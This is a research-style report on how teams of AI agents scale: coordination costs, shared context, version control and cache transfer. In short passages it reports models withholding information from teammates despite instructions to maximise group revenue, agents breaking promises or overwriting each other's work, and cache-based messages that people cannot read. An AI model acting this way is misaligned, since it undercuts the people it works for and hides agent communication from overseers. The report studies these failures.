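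OpenAI staff did some of the organizing. An early breakthrough came from a much smaller team of nearly 100 agents, which worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations. These equations describe a fluid without viscosity, and the agents showed that they too can break down. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from other problems, and gave them the Euler result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups" (TechSpot, 2026).

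The origin of the method is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies this and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it acknowledges that rumours of a breakthrough prompted the effort. If the allegation were true, the run would be weaker evidence that 10,000 agents can find a new approach, though it would still show that they can carry one through.

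In October, in its next large release, OpenAI published 372 results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens, thousands of times fewer than Navier–Stokes took. They consider at least three of the results to be of the highest theoretical interest. Some very hard problems evidently don't need a team. Navier–Stokes may have needed one, but the published record doesn't settle it, because OpenAI didn't report giving the problem to a single agent, or to a hundred agents for longer.

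### Active agents, total sessions and separate tasks

Reports of "thousands of agents" can refer to agents working at the same time, all the sessions started during a project, or unrelated sessions.

| Run | Active at once | Sessions in total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | nearly 2,000 | two weeks |
| Cursor's browser | about 2,000 at peak, 300 per machine | thousands | about a week |
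| Fermat, first proof | dozens | not stated | about 11 days |
| Fermat, second proof | 1,000 | not stated | 28.7 hours |
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | not stated | 88 hours |
| P versus NP, no answer yet | 117 | 5,369 | first 20 hours |
| OpenAI's October results | one per problem in almost all cases | about 4,000 problems tried | about 3 hours of computing per result |

A project can start many more sessions than it has agents at work at any one time. One example is the attempt on P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, which the design-tool company Brilliant has run in public since November 22. Based on figures in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026), about twenty hours in, the project had started 46 sessions for every agent then at work. If the number of active agents had stayed constant, an average session would have lasted about 26 minutes.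 The same calculation gives an average of nearly three hours for the C compiler project.

In OpenAI's October results, by contrast, a single agent made each of the 4,000 attempts, so the agents would not have been working together even if all the attempts had run at once. Most of the instances in estimates of worldwide capacity would also be working alone, on separate tasks for separate users.

The Navier–Stokes team was also small compared with OpenAI's computing capacity. With long contexts, a GB200 rack can run roughly 300 to 700 instances of Kimi K2.6, so 10,000 instances would fit on 14 to 33 racks. Thirty-three racks have about as much computing power as 6,000 H100s, or 0.3 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI's internal model is probably much larger than Kimi K2.6, but even if it needed ten times as many chips, the team would have used about 3 percent of that capacity.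 OpenAI still had to take agents off other problems to concentrate on this one, so a team can be limited by the share of chips a company will give to one experiment long before the company runs out of chips.

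## What does coordination cost as agents are added?

OpenAI's 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while they worked on Navier–Stokes. A team of that size contains about 50 million pairs of agents, so if each message went to one recipient, more than 90 percent of the pairs never exchanged a message.

Coordination overhead is the extra tokens, turns or time that a group of agents uses beyond what one agent would use on the same task. How fast it grows as agents are added depends on how many others each agent has to exchange information with.

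### Channels and layers

If every agent in a team of n can talk to every other, the team has n(n − 1)/2 channels, because each agent has n − 1 partners and each channel joins two agents. In a hierarchy, each worker has a channel only to its lead, and each lead has one to the lead above it. If each lead handles ten agents, a hundred workers need 100 channels to their ten leads, and those leads need ten channels to a single top lead.

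| Workers | Channels if all talk to all | Links in a hierarchy of tens | Layers of leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 110 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,110 | 3 |
| 10,000 | about 50 million | 11,110 | 4 |

Communicating through channels uses tokens. Suppose each agent posts one 500-token update per round and all the others read it. In a team of ten, each agent reads 4,500 tokens per round. In a team of 100, each reads 49,500, and the team as a whole reads nearly 5 million. With 10,000 agents, each would read nearly 5 million tokens per round, about five times the context window of Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

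A hierarchy avoids this but adds layers. With 100 workers, a fact has to pass through three leads to get from a worker in one group to a worker in another. With 10,000 workers it may have to pass through seven, and each lead can delay it or summarize it badly. Removing the layers can overload the lead at the top. If 100 workers each sent one lead a 2,000-token report, the reports alone would fill a 200,000-token context window. Cursor ran into a similar bottleneck when hundreds of its workers had to wait for one integrator.

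Software companies had this problem long before they had agents. According to Brooks's law, from Frederick Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers need help from people who are already busy, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, ask whether something similar happens to agents. A new agent has to use tokens to read about the project before it can contribute, though it doesn't need weeks of training.

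### Five designs on the same budget

The broadest controlled test of coordination overhead compares a single agent with four kinds of team. It first appeared in December 2025, and its latest version covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The nine main models come from OpenAI (GPT-5 and two smaller versions), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5).

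| Design | How it works | Turns per task | Overhead | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent takes up to ten steps | 7.2 | 0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Three agents work apart, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | Three agents debate for three rounds | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralized | An orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
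| Hybrid | As centralized, but subagents also exchange some messages | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

The overhead percentages match the extra turns exactly (44.3 turns is 515 percent more than 7.2) and don't measure extra money. The researchers matched the designs at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, so the agents in a team had to share what a single agent could use alone. The study's figures for success per 1,000 tokens imply that centralized teams used about three times as many tokens as single agents, so the match may not have covered everything the agents read and wrote.

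Averaged over everything, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents. That average conceals very large differences between tasks.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: questions for an entry-level analyst | 35% | centralized, +81% | independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus: finding facts across websites | 32% | decentralized, +9% | independent, −35% |
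| Workbench: common office tasks | 63% | decentralized, +6% | independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench: command-line jobs | 34% | independent, +2% | centralized, −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 52% | hybrid, −2% | independent, −15% |
| PlanCraft: making objects in Minecraft | 57% | hybrid, −39% | independent, −70% |

(Changes are relative to the single agent, so +81 percent on Finance Agent means a rise from 35 to 63 percent.)

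The records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe look-up to one agent, an inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third. The look-up was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so two of the three had nothing useful to do. On a question about a merger, by contrast, one agent in a team could study news about regulators while others read the company's filings and assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another, and its research was too shallow and too narrow.

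The small differences in the table deserve little weight. The researchers ran only 20 tasks from each of SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so the result for one model with one design is typically uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

### How a fixed budget runs out

The researchers fitted a formula to the number of turns:

total turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Here n is the number of agents. Because the exponent is above 1, the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. The formula predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten.

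With a budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens, a single agent that takes 7.2 turns has about 670 tokens per turn. On the same budget, a centralized team has about 170 and a hybrid team about 110. Ten agents would have about 30, or roughly one sentence. The researchers conclude that at a fixed budget, reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents, and they call this a hard ceiling.

Calling the ceiling "hard" seems too strong. The main experiments used no more than four agents, and the formula is fitted to averages for whole designs. Three independent agents took 11.4 turns and three debating agents took 26.1, so the way agents communicate matters at least as much as their number in this range. The researchers also ran two Gemini models with up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while gains for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro shrank beyond five in the centralized design.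 The ceiling is better understood as a consequence of the token budget. With ten times as many tokens, ten agents would have about 300 per turn.

The study's best-known numbers are its error amplification factors, which, relative to a single agent, are 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized ones. They are estimates, based on the tokens in the records, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Independent teams failed on 63 percent of tasks and single agents on 53 percent, a ratio of 1.2, and the other designs failed about as often as single agents. The ranking of the factors makes sense, since an orchestrator can check reports before combining them and an independent team has no agent to do so. But once the researchers controlled for other measures of coordination, the amplification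 factor had no statistically significant effect on success by itself (p = 0.66).

Several other effects are weak too. The full statistical model, with 20 parameters, explains about 37 percent of the variation in results not used to fit it. With only six benchmarks, most of the significant findings lose significance after correcting for the similarity between results from the same benchmark. For example, the p-value for the finding that inefficient teams do especially badly on tasks with many tools rises from 0.002 to 0.2. A related finding, that overhead hurts more on such tasks, was highly significant on the first four benchmarks but isn't on all six.

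The researchers describe "capability saturation" as their most robust result, meaning that adding agents brings little once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. But the p-value they cite for it, 0.004, is for the tendency of teams to do better on tasks where single agents also do better. Saturation corresponds to the interaction between single-agent success and the number of agents, which has a p-value of 0.105 after the same correction. Saturation is still plausible, because an agent that usually succeeds leaves less to improve, but the 45 percent threshold is a rough guide at best.

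### Eight copies of one model

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu et al., June 2026) tries to isolate the effect of the number of agents by running one to eight of them on the same model. Each agent had its own personality, beliefs and expertise. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, and each read the whole conversation so far before replying. The first agent then wrote the final answer.

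This arrangement makes token use grow with the square of the number of agents, because more agents write more replies and each reply has more text before it. Suppose every reply has 300 tokens and the conversation lasts three rounds. Two agents write six replies and read 6,300 tokens of conversation in total, including the first agent's rereading of everything for the final answer. Eight agents write 24 replies and read 90,000 tokens, about 14 times as much.

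Li and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, two families of open models from 2024, on six university subjects and a set of analogies. Versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters did worse as agents were added. With those ten times as large, accuracy tended to rise, peak and then fall. The researchers apply this "inverted U" pattern only to "sufficiently driven" teams, meaning those that match or beat a single agent for at least two team sizes.

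The clearest example of a peak is Qwen2.5-72B on abstract algebra, where accuracy rose from 61 percent with two agents to 73 percent with four, then fell to 65 percent with eight. Each figure comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the scores were 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. A difference of six answers is weak evidence for a peak. Some of the declines are much larger. Llama 3.1-70B gave 30 correct answers in formal logic with one agent and 13 with eight. On college physics, however, the same model did best with seven agents. The experiment is good evidence that a long conversation can seriously reduce accuracy, but much weaker evidence for any particular best number of agents.

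Longer conversations could also lower accuracy simply because models handle long texts badly. To test this, Li and colleagues added neutral filler to keep the text the same length for every team size. Accuracy still rose and then fell as the team grew. They also tried AutoGen, a program for group discussions in which the order of speakers can change. Llama's accuracy in abstract algebra reached 75 percent with four or five agents and dropped to 50 percent with six.

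The transcripts show that many of the extra tokens went to repetition and pleasantries. In one discussion of a standard programming exercise, the agents agreed on the best solution early, spent the remaining rounds repeating themselves and considering worse ones, and then submitted the original proposal. On a philosophy question, teams of four or five filled their turns with apologies and praise.

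### Thirty-two agents building a website

Wu and colleagues tested larger teams in November 2026. Their agents built eight web applications, including a shop, a library system and a birthday reminder. The number of agents went from 1 to 32, while the roles stayed the same: product manager, architect, engineer and project manager. All the agents ran a version of Kimi K2.

The researchers found that as they added agents, total tokens kept rising, while tokens per agent fell at first and then rose. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents for seven of the applications and at six for the eighth, a cinema booking system.

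Wu and colleagues call the team size with the fewest tokens per agent optimal, but a single agent used the fewest tokens in total to build the same application. Tokens per agent fall whenever the total grows more slowly than the team. If one agent used 100,000 tokens and eight used 400,000, the average would halve while the total quadrupled. The researchers didn't compare the quality of the applications across team sizes, so we can't tell whether eight agents built anything better. Beyond the minimum, each new agent adds more tokens to the total than the existing agents use on average, which is what one would expect coordination to cause eventually in a free-for-all.

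They then tested a remedy that Brooks had proposed for people, the "surgical team", in which specialists work through a central coordinator. On five applications, the team delivered 84 percent of the required functions, compared with 51 percent for MetaGPT, an older system that also assigns agents fixed roles. But it used four times as many tokens and took nearly six times as long, so the design may not account for all of the improvement. In a separate comparison, the team scored 86 percent and Claude Code, which the researchers treat as a single agent, scored 82 percent. The two used about the same number of tokens, but the team took a third longer.

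### Why much larger teams can still work

A thousand agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem, even though three or four agents are already too many at a fixed budget. One large difference is that the thousand agents had a much larger budget.

| Team | Agents | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized team in the five-design comparison | 4 | about 1,200 |
| C compiler | 16 | about 9 million |
| Fermat, second proof | 1,000 | about 2 million |
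| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | about 13 million |

(The first row counts reasoning tokens and the others output tokens. The last row assumes that the 10,000 agents did all the work.)

Suppose an agent uses 1,000 tokens to read an assignment and write a report. Three subagents would then use 3,000 tokens, or 62.5% of a 4,800-token budget. For an agent with a budget of 13 million tokens, the same 1,000 tokens would be less than 0.01%.

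Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) let the budget grow with the team in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent must rebuild a program from a working copy and its documentation, without seeing its code. A lead agent with four or five workers did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. The team also took about 3.5 times as long as a single agent when the lead waited for its workers. Letting the lead keep working in the meantime reduced this to 1.4 times but lowered the score by about 6 points, because the lead often acted on partial results or finished before its workers had.

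This result shows that a team can turn extra spending into better programs, but not that a team is the best way to spend the money, because the single agent never got the team's larger budget. *CooperBench* (2026), a test in which coding agents share a job, describes a "curse of coordination", in which cooperating agents do much worse than one agent with the same total workload. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) summarizes the finding as two models together performing worse than one alone.

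The benefit of adding agents depends on how they exchange information as well as on their budget. In their main experiments, Samway and colleagues allowed no messages between workers. Each worker saw only its own assignment and reported to the lead at the end, so each new worker added only one communication link. The number of useful workers then depended on their job. Adding planners, who explored how the original program behaved, kept raising the score as the team grew. Adding programmers beyond four didn't help, because they split the code into more files for the lead to fit together. Adding testers beyond four didn't help either, because they found little new.

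A lead whose workers only planned did as well as one whose workers also wrote and tested code, at half the cost. A strong lead with cheap planners got 47.5 percent of the improvement of an all-strong team for 13.9 percent of the added cost. With cheap programmers, the result was worse than a single strong agent's. With spending directed this way, a mixed team of 17 came within 1.4 points of a team of five strong agents and cost 70 percent less. On another benchmark, which supplies the layout of the code in advance, planning mattered less and programmers were the most useful workers.

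When the parts of a task affect one another, agents need to account for their effects on each other's work. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), each agent plans routes for some of the robots in a shared space, and a good route for one robot may block another. Three agents rarely avoided collisions when each improved only its own routes. The paper's protocol corrects each agent's goal to reflect its effect on the others. With it, the same three agents avoided collisions in every run and found better plans than one agent controlling all the robots. On a larger task, six agents searched only about twice as fast as one.

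Other researchers have used structure to go well beyond eight agents. Li and colleagues cite work by Qian and colleagues (2025), who arranged agents in a network where each passes its results only to certain others. Performance kept improving, though eventually more slowly, as the network grew to hundreds or thousands of agents. Cursor's SQLite experiment, in which a reorganized team had far fewer conflicts, also suggests that structure helps.

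The evidence is mixed on whether better models remove the problem. The five-design comparison included a small test of three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, in which the best team design improved on a single agent by 7 percent for GPT-5.2, 39 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 41 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The study's formula had predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three, but it was best for none. Stronger models can follow a more complicated plan, but they also need less help, as OpenAI's hundreds of single-agent results in October showed. Capable models also don't necessarily cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested agents that had instructions to maximize the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping one another. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. Several capable models withheld information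 for no benefit. Small rewards for sharing helped these models, while explicit rules for communication roughly doubled the results of models that cooperated but were less capable.

Studies of larger teams may disagree partly because they measure teams by the number of agents. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that some researchers report gains from ten agents and others report none, with no common scale for comparing them. It proposes using a small pilot to estimate how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. If that number levels off as the team grows, extra agents mostly add repetition. Ten agents searching ten different archives are likely to contribute more independent evidence than ten discussing the same algebra question.

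The length of the job also changes how often agents need to talk. Debating teams in the five-design comparison sent about 11 messages per task, or one for every 450 reasoning tokens. The Navier–Stokes agents sent one for every 48,000 output tokens, about a hundredth as often. An agent answering a multiple-choice question has little to do between messages, while one working on a lemma or a software module can be busy for hours. Long projects may also outgrow one context window, and then even a single agent has to do work similar to coordination, writing notes for its later sessions and reading them again.

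None of this shows that coordination takes up little of a large team's time or budget. Anthropic's figures for the second Fermat team don't show how long its agents spent waiting for one another. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported a run with a tenth as many agents and the same total budget, which would show how much of that budget a team of a thousand or ten thousand agents loses because of its size.

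## What is lost when instances do not share a context?

A hundred agents with million-token context windows can hold 100 million tokens between them, but each agent can use only the tokens in its own window. It has no access to what the others have read or decided unless a person, a program or another agent passes that on.

### What briefs and reports cost

Suppose a lead agent with a history of 142,000 tokens, the median input in the AgentX coding sessions, starts 100 subagents. Giving each subagent the whole history takes 14.2 million input tokens in total, compared with 100,000 if each gets a 1,000-token brief instead.

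Caching narrows the gap. If all 100 subagents start with exactly the same history, the chips can process it once and keep a single copy of its KV cache, which for Kimi K2.6 takes 5 gigabytes instead of 500. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a cost formula based on the prices of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a token read from the cache costs a tenth as much as a fresh one. Under that formula, giving the shared history to all 100 subagents costs as much as 1.42 million fresh tokens, still 14 times as much as the briefs. This cost recurs at every turn, so a subagent that takes 50 turns uses the equivalent of 710,000 fresh tokens to reread the history it started with.

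The chips can share one copy of the keys and values only while the text is identical from the first token onwards, because each token's keys and values depend on everything before it. Once the subagents start work, each adds its own text, and the chips must store the keys and values for it separately. A hundred agents that have each read 142,000 tokens of different files need the full 500 gigabytes, as much memory as the model's weights.

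Subagents' reports take up room in the lead agent's context window. If a thousand subagents each send back 1,000 tokens, they fill a million-token window. If ten intermediate agents condense those reports into summaries of 1,000 tokens each, the lead reads only 10,000 tokens. But if each subagent read 142,000 tokens, the lead receives only one token for every 14,200 the subagents read.

### Cognition's argument against splitting the work

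Most of a long history is irrelevant to any one part of a task, but Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in a June 2025 post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents" that a well-written brief is not enough. *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes the post's two principles. The first is to share full records of what agents have done, not just individual messages. The second is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

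The interview *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) retells Yan's example of subagents building a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One builds a background that looks like a Mario game, and another builds a bird from a different game. If both had the lead agent's full history, they would know which game they were copying. But they would still make separate choices about style and how their code connects, and neither would see the other's choices in time to match them.

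Yan therefore preferred agents that work one after another, each given the full history of what the earlier ones had seen and done. That history eventually outgrows the context window, so Cognition trained a model to pick out the parts worth keeping. Yan made an exception for subagents that only read, for example to find a file, because they make few decisions that could conflict.

A day after Yan's post, Anthropic described its research system, in which several subagents search in parallel. The two companies disagreed less than it seemed. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* (2025) points out that both considered context the hard part, and that systems that mainly read are easier to build than systems that write. *The Case Against Multi-Agents* (2025), an early reply, adds that a system in which one model compresses context for another is already multi-agent. In *You Should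 Build Multi-Agents*, Cosine, a competitor of Cognition, compares dismissing such systems to dismissing multi-core processors in 2005. That comparison also helps Yan's case, since extra cores speed up a program only if its parts can run separately.

### Two coding agents, one codebase

*CooperBench* tests how well coding agents cooperate. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents add different features to the same software. The features are compatible but affect overlapping code. Each agent works on its own copy and can message the other at any time, and the benchmark then merges the two copies. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both features.

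The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. This reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate, because agents told each other which lines they would edit but often left out what the new code would do. The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42 percent, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. Another 32 percent failed because of broken promises, and 26 percent because of poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

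On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 69 percent with two agents to 30 percent with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, some of that decline was inevitable, because a task succeeds only when every feature works. If each feature had the same independent chance of working, 69 percent success with two features would imply 47 percent with four. Coordination problems may explain the rest of the decline, though the sample is small.

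Mediratta and colleagues tested newer models in November 2026, in a setting where two people give separate requests to two agents. In some pairs, both requests require changing the same code, and the obvious changes are incompatible, though a solution that satisfies both exists. In other pairs, the agents have to agree on an interface, such as whether a function returns a list or a dictionary. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 pairs of the first kind and 35 of the second.

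| Arrangement | Both requests met, clashing pairs | Both requests met, interface pairs | Cost, clashing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.0 |
| A lead that gives each request to a subagent | 58% | 77% | 1.6 |
| Two agents in turn | 54% | 77% | 1.2 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.2 |
| Two at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 1.1 |
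| Two at once, with messages in a shared file | 20% | 63% | 1.4 |
| Two at once, with inboxes and agreed checkpoints | 32% | 77% | 2.2 |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% | 2.7 |

(Costs are relative to one agent with both requests.)

Two agents that knew each other's requests did nearly as well as one agent, so most of the loss came from missing information. Any agent with a message channel could have supplied it by forwarding its own request. But recipients never read about a third of the messages, and they read only 21 to 23 percent before their first edit, because agents mostly checked at the start and end of their work. The messages were better than those in *CooperBench*. Agents discussed the disputed code in 88 percent of the conversations about clashing requests and reached a concrete agreement in 59 percent.

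When agents knew both requests, they usually agreed on which of them would own the disputed code. Runs with an owner succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for runs without one. In 15 percent of these conversations, one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew, which is sensible for two agents but defeats the purpose of a team.

Taking turns recovered most of the loss and used almost no extra tokens. But it is slower, since in a team of 100 each agent would have to wait for 99 others. Briefing subagents also worked fairly well for Opus 4.8, but success fell more for six combinations of open models and agent software. Their average on clashing pairs dropped from 60 percent with one agent to 46 percent with a lead and subagents.

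### What version control misses

Version control software such as Git combines the agents' changes and reports a conflict when two of them have edited the same lines. This takes few tokens, but Git only compares text and doesn't check whether the combined program works. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which one agent makes a shop's software keep recently used prices in memory, and another adds a function that updates prices in the database. The changes merge without a conflict, and the shop then displays old prices.

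Xia and colleagues altered 12 helper functions in Django, a widely used web framework, while GPT-5.5 wrote code that relied on the old versions. The two changes interfered in 105 of 108 runs. A short message about the finished change prevented the failure in 82 percent of runs. In a simpler version of the test, messages of about 130 tokens removed 98 percent of the failures. The missing context was therefore tiny, but the messages were complete and accurate because the researchers generated them from finished changes. An agent that is still working may not yet know what it will change.

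Such failures may be much rarer in ordinary work. When agents redid 417 pairs of real Django changes, only one run out of 834 showed interference. But people had already reviewed the original changes, and the researchers kept only pairs that merged cleanly. In one batch, about 36 percent of the candidate pairs had textual conflicts. The rate for a team of agents working in parallel probably lies between these two results, but they are not enough to estimate it more precisely.

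Version control also records who changed what, and agents can misread that record. Mediratta and colleagues had agents work on code in turn. When the agents could see the edit history as well as the current code, one agent overwrote another's work in 30 percent of hand-offs, up from 15 percent when they saw only the code. The agents often treated another agent's edits as failed attempts at the request they had been given themselves.

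### Shared logs and message boards

Another way to share context is a log that every agent can read and add to. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents choose tasks from a queue and post short entries about facts they have established, approaches that failed and tasks they have finished. They link to files in their entries, so other agents can read a summary first and open the files only if they need them. The log replaces the lead agent, which can lose details when it relays one subagent's findings to another.

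On ten long command-line tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, two agents with a shared log succeeded 93 percent of the time. Claude Code succeeded 82 percent of the time on its own and 80 percent with its built-in subagents. The shared-log setup also cost the least, at about $18 per task, compared with $20 for Claude Code on its own and $31 with subagents. With GPT-6 Astra, sharing a log raised accuracy by 13 points but cost about 50 percent more than a single agent. In one task that Mao and colleagues examined closely, Claude Code's lead agent spent 73 percent of its time waiting for subagents.

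These are large gains, but on only ten tasks. Each agent also worked in its own workspace and submitted its own complete solution, so the team never had to merge its work into one product. Four agents were faster than two but 3 to 4 points less accurate. Mao and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to agents relying more on parts others had built, so one defect could end up in several solutions.

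*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) coordinated up to 1,024 agents through a log, Git and a message board, without a lead agent. Each team had six hours to rebuild the document converter pandoc, and all agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent passed 34 percent of the tests, 128 agents passed 51 percent, and 1,024 passed 55 percent, while total agent time rose from 6 hours to more than 6,000. This is good evidence that so many agents can share one project without making the result worse, but rather weak evidence that adding the last 900 or so was worthwhile.

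The system forwards each new log entry to every other agent, so if 1,024 agents each post one 100-token entry, every agent has about 102,000 more tokens to read. Agents have to post rarely and briefly, or the software has to filter what each one receives. Agensh shows agents recent entries and lets them search for older ones.

### When a fresh context helps

Working without the other agents' context can also help an agent, because models tend to make worse decisions as their contexts grow, a problem developers call context rot. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested this on three difficult programs. It compared continuing a single agent's unfinished code in the same session with handing that code to a series of new sessions with empty contexts. The new sessions made faster early progress in every comparison, while the old ones tended to keep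 making small edits to the same code with little improvement.

A single agent can also get this benefit by restarting itself. On randomly chosen tasks, Lyu and colleagues found that parallel subagents raised the share of tests passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent. Some of that gain came from extra checking. On one hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47 percent of the tests alone and 77 percent with subagents. It passed 75 percent alone when the instructions included a sentence telling it to try out the original program first.

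Cognition now uses fresh contexts too. In April 2026 it announced that Devin used several agents for certain jobs (Cognition, 2026). According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), one of these jobs is code review. The reviewing agent sees the changed code but not the conversation that led to it, and it finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin submits. Cognition classifies 58 percent of these bugs as severe. The agent that wrote the code then uses its fuller context to decide which of the reviewer's complaints to act on. These are Cognition's own figures, and it doesn't compare them with results from a reviewer that has seen the whole conversation.

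Cognition's new rule is that only one agent should write while the others advise. It makes an exception for larger projects, where a manager Devin gives separate pieces of work to child Devins, which write their own code. Yan explained in Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents* that each child works on its own machine, in relative isolation, to leave little room for conflict. When Cognition let Devins message one another freely, the result was chaotic. Cognition has yet to work out how a child can pass on a discovery that should change what its siblings are doing.

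So Yan's original argument has held up better than the advice in the post's title. Conflicting decisions are still the main danger, but developers have found ways to divide work so that fewer decisions can conflict. Cognition still considers unstructured swarms mostly a distraction. The Agensh result is some evidence against that view, though the agents followed a strict routine for claiming and merging work. Zhan and colleagues also compared them with smaller teams of the same kind rather than with a hierarchy.

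### Passing on internal states

When agents communicate in text, the sender must write its message one token at a time and the receiver must process it from the beginning. If both run the same model, the sender can hand over its KV cache instead. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) lists nine methods that do this. In *Agent Primitives* (2026), for example, the software joins the sender's cache to the cache of the receiver's instructions and renumbers the positions so that the two represent one continuous text. The receiver then continues as if it had processed everything the sender had.

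Different models need a translation step because their caches have different structures. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trains a separate network to translate, and reports accuracy about 3 to 5 percent higher than with text and an average speedup of 2.5 times. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu object in *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) that this method requires both models to have the same context, so it does not suit agents that have read different things. Their alternative sends a compressed summary of what the receiver lacks, and in early experiments it was 8.5 times as fast as text and more accurate. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) removes the need to train a translator for every pair of models and cuts the wait for the receiver's first token to as little as one-twelfth.

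The main drawback of sending a cache instead of text is its size. A 1,000-token report takes about 5 kilobytes as text and 35 megabytes as a Kimi K2.6 cache, and a history of 142,000 tokens takes 5 gigabytes as a cache. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a method that keeps only 10 to 20 percent of the positions, which would still leave at least half a gigabyte for that history. Without such compression, a transferred cache also takes up as much of the receiver's context window as the text would, so a thousand of these reports would still fill a million-token window. People can't read a cache either, which makes it harder to check what one agent has told another.

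Handing over a cache suits agents that work in sequence. It does less for agents that work at the same time, because the cache covers only what the sender had processed up to that point. If the sender later revises a conclusion, the receiver's copy is out of date.

### What copies of one model have in common

Copies with identical weights can transfer information directly, without translation, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes. They also share the same general knowledge and skills, so a brief doesn't have to explain a programming language or a standard method. Instructions that work for one copy will usually work for another. In Agensh, all 1,024 agents had the same prompt apart from an ID number, and some still became specialists in combining other agents' work.

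The weights contain nothing about what another copy is doing now. In Mediratta and colleagues' main test, both agents were Claude Opus 4.8, and telling each that the other existed didn't significantly help. A copy might predict fairly well how another copy would handle a request, but only if it knew what the request was.

Training could teach copies to make better use of the information they do receive, for instance by checking messages before editing. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that developers will increasingly train agents to cooperate instead of relying on elaborate prompts. Since all copies share the same weights, every copy would have the habits learned in training.

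## Do errors multiply or cancel across many instances?

Copies of a model share its weaknesses as well as its skills. How much this matters depends on how the instances combine their work. Errors multiply if each instance does a different part and every part must be right, but they can cancel if all the instances answer the same question and vote.

Suppose each instance gets its part right 99 percent of the time. The chance that 100 parts are all right is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. For that chance to reach 90 percent, each part has to be 99.9 percent reliable, or 99.99 percent if there are 1,000 parts.

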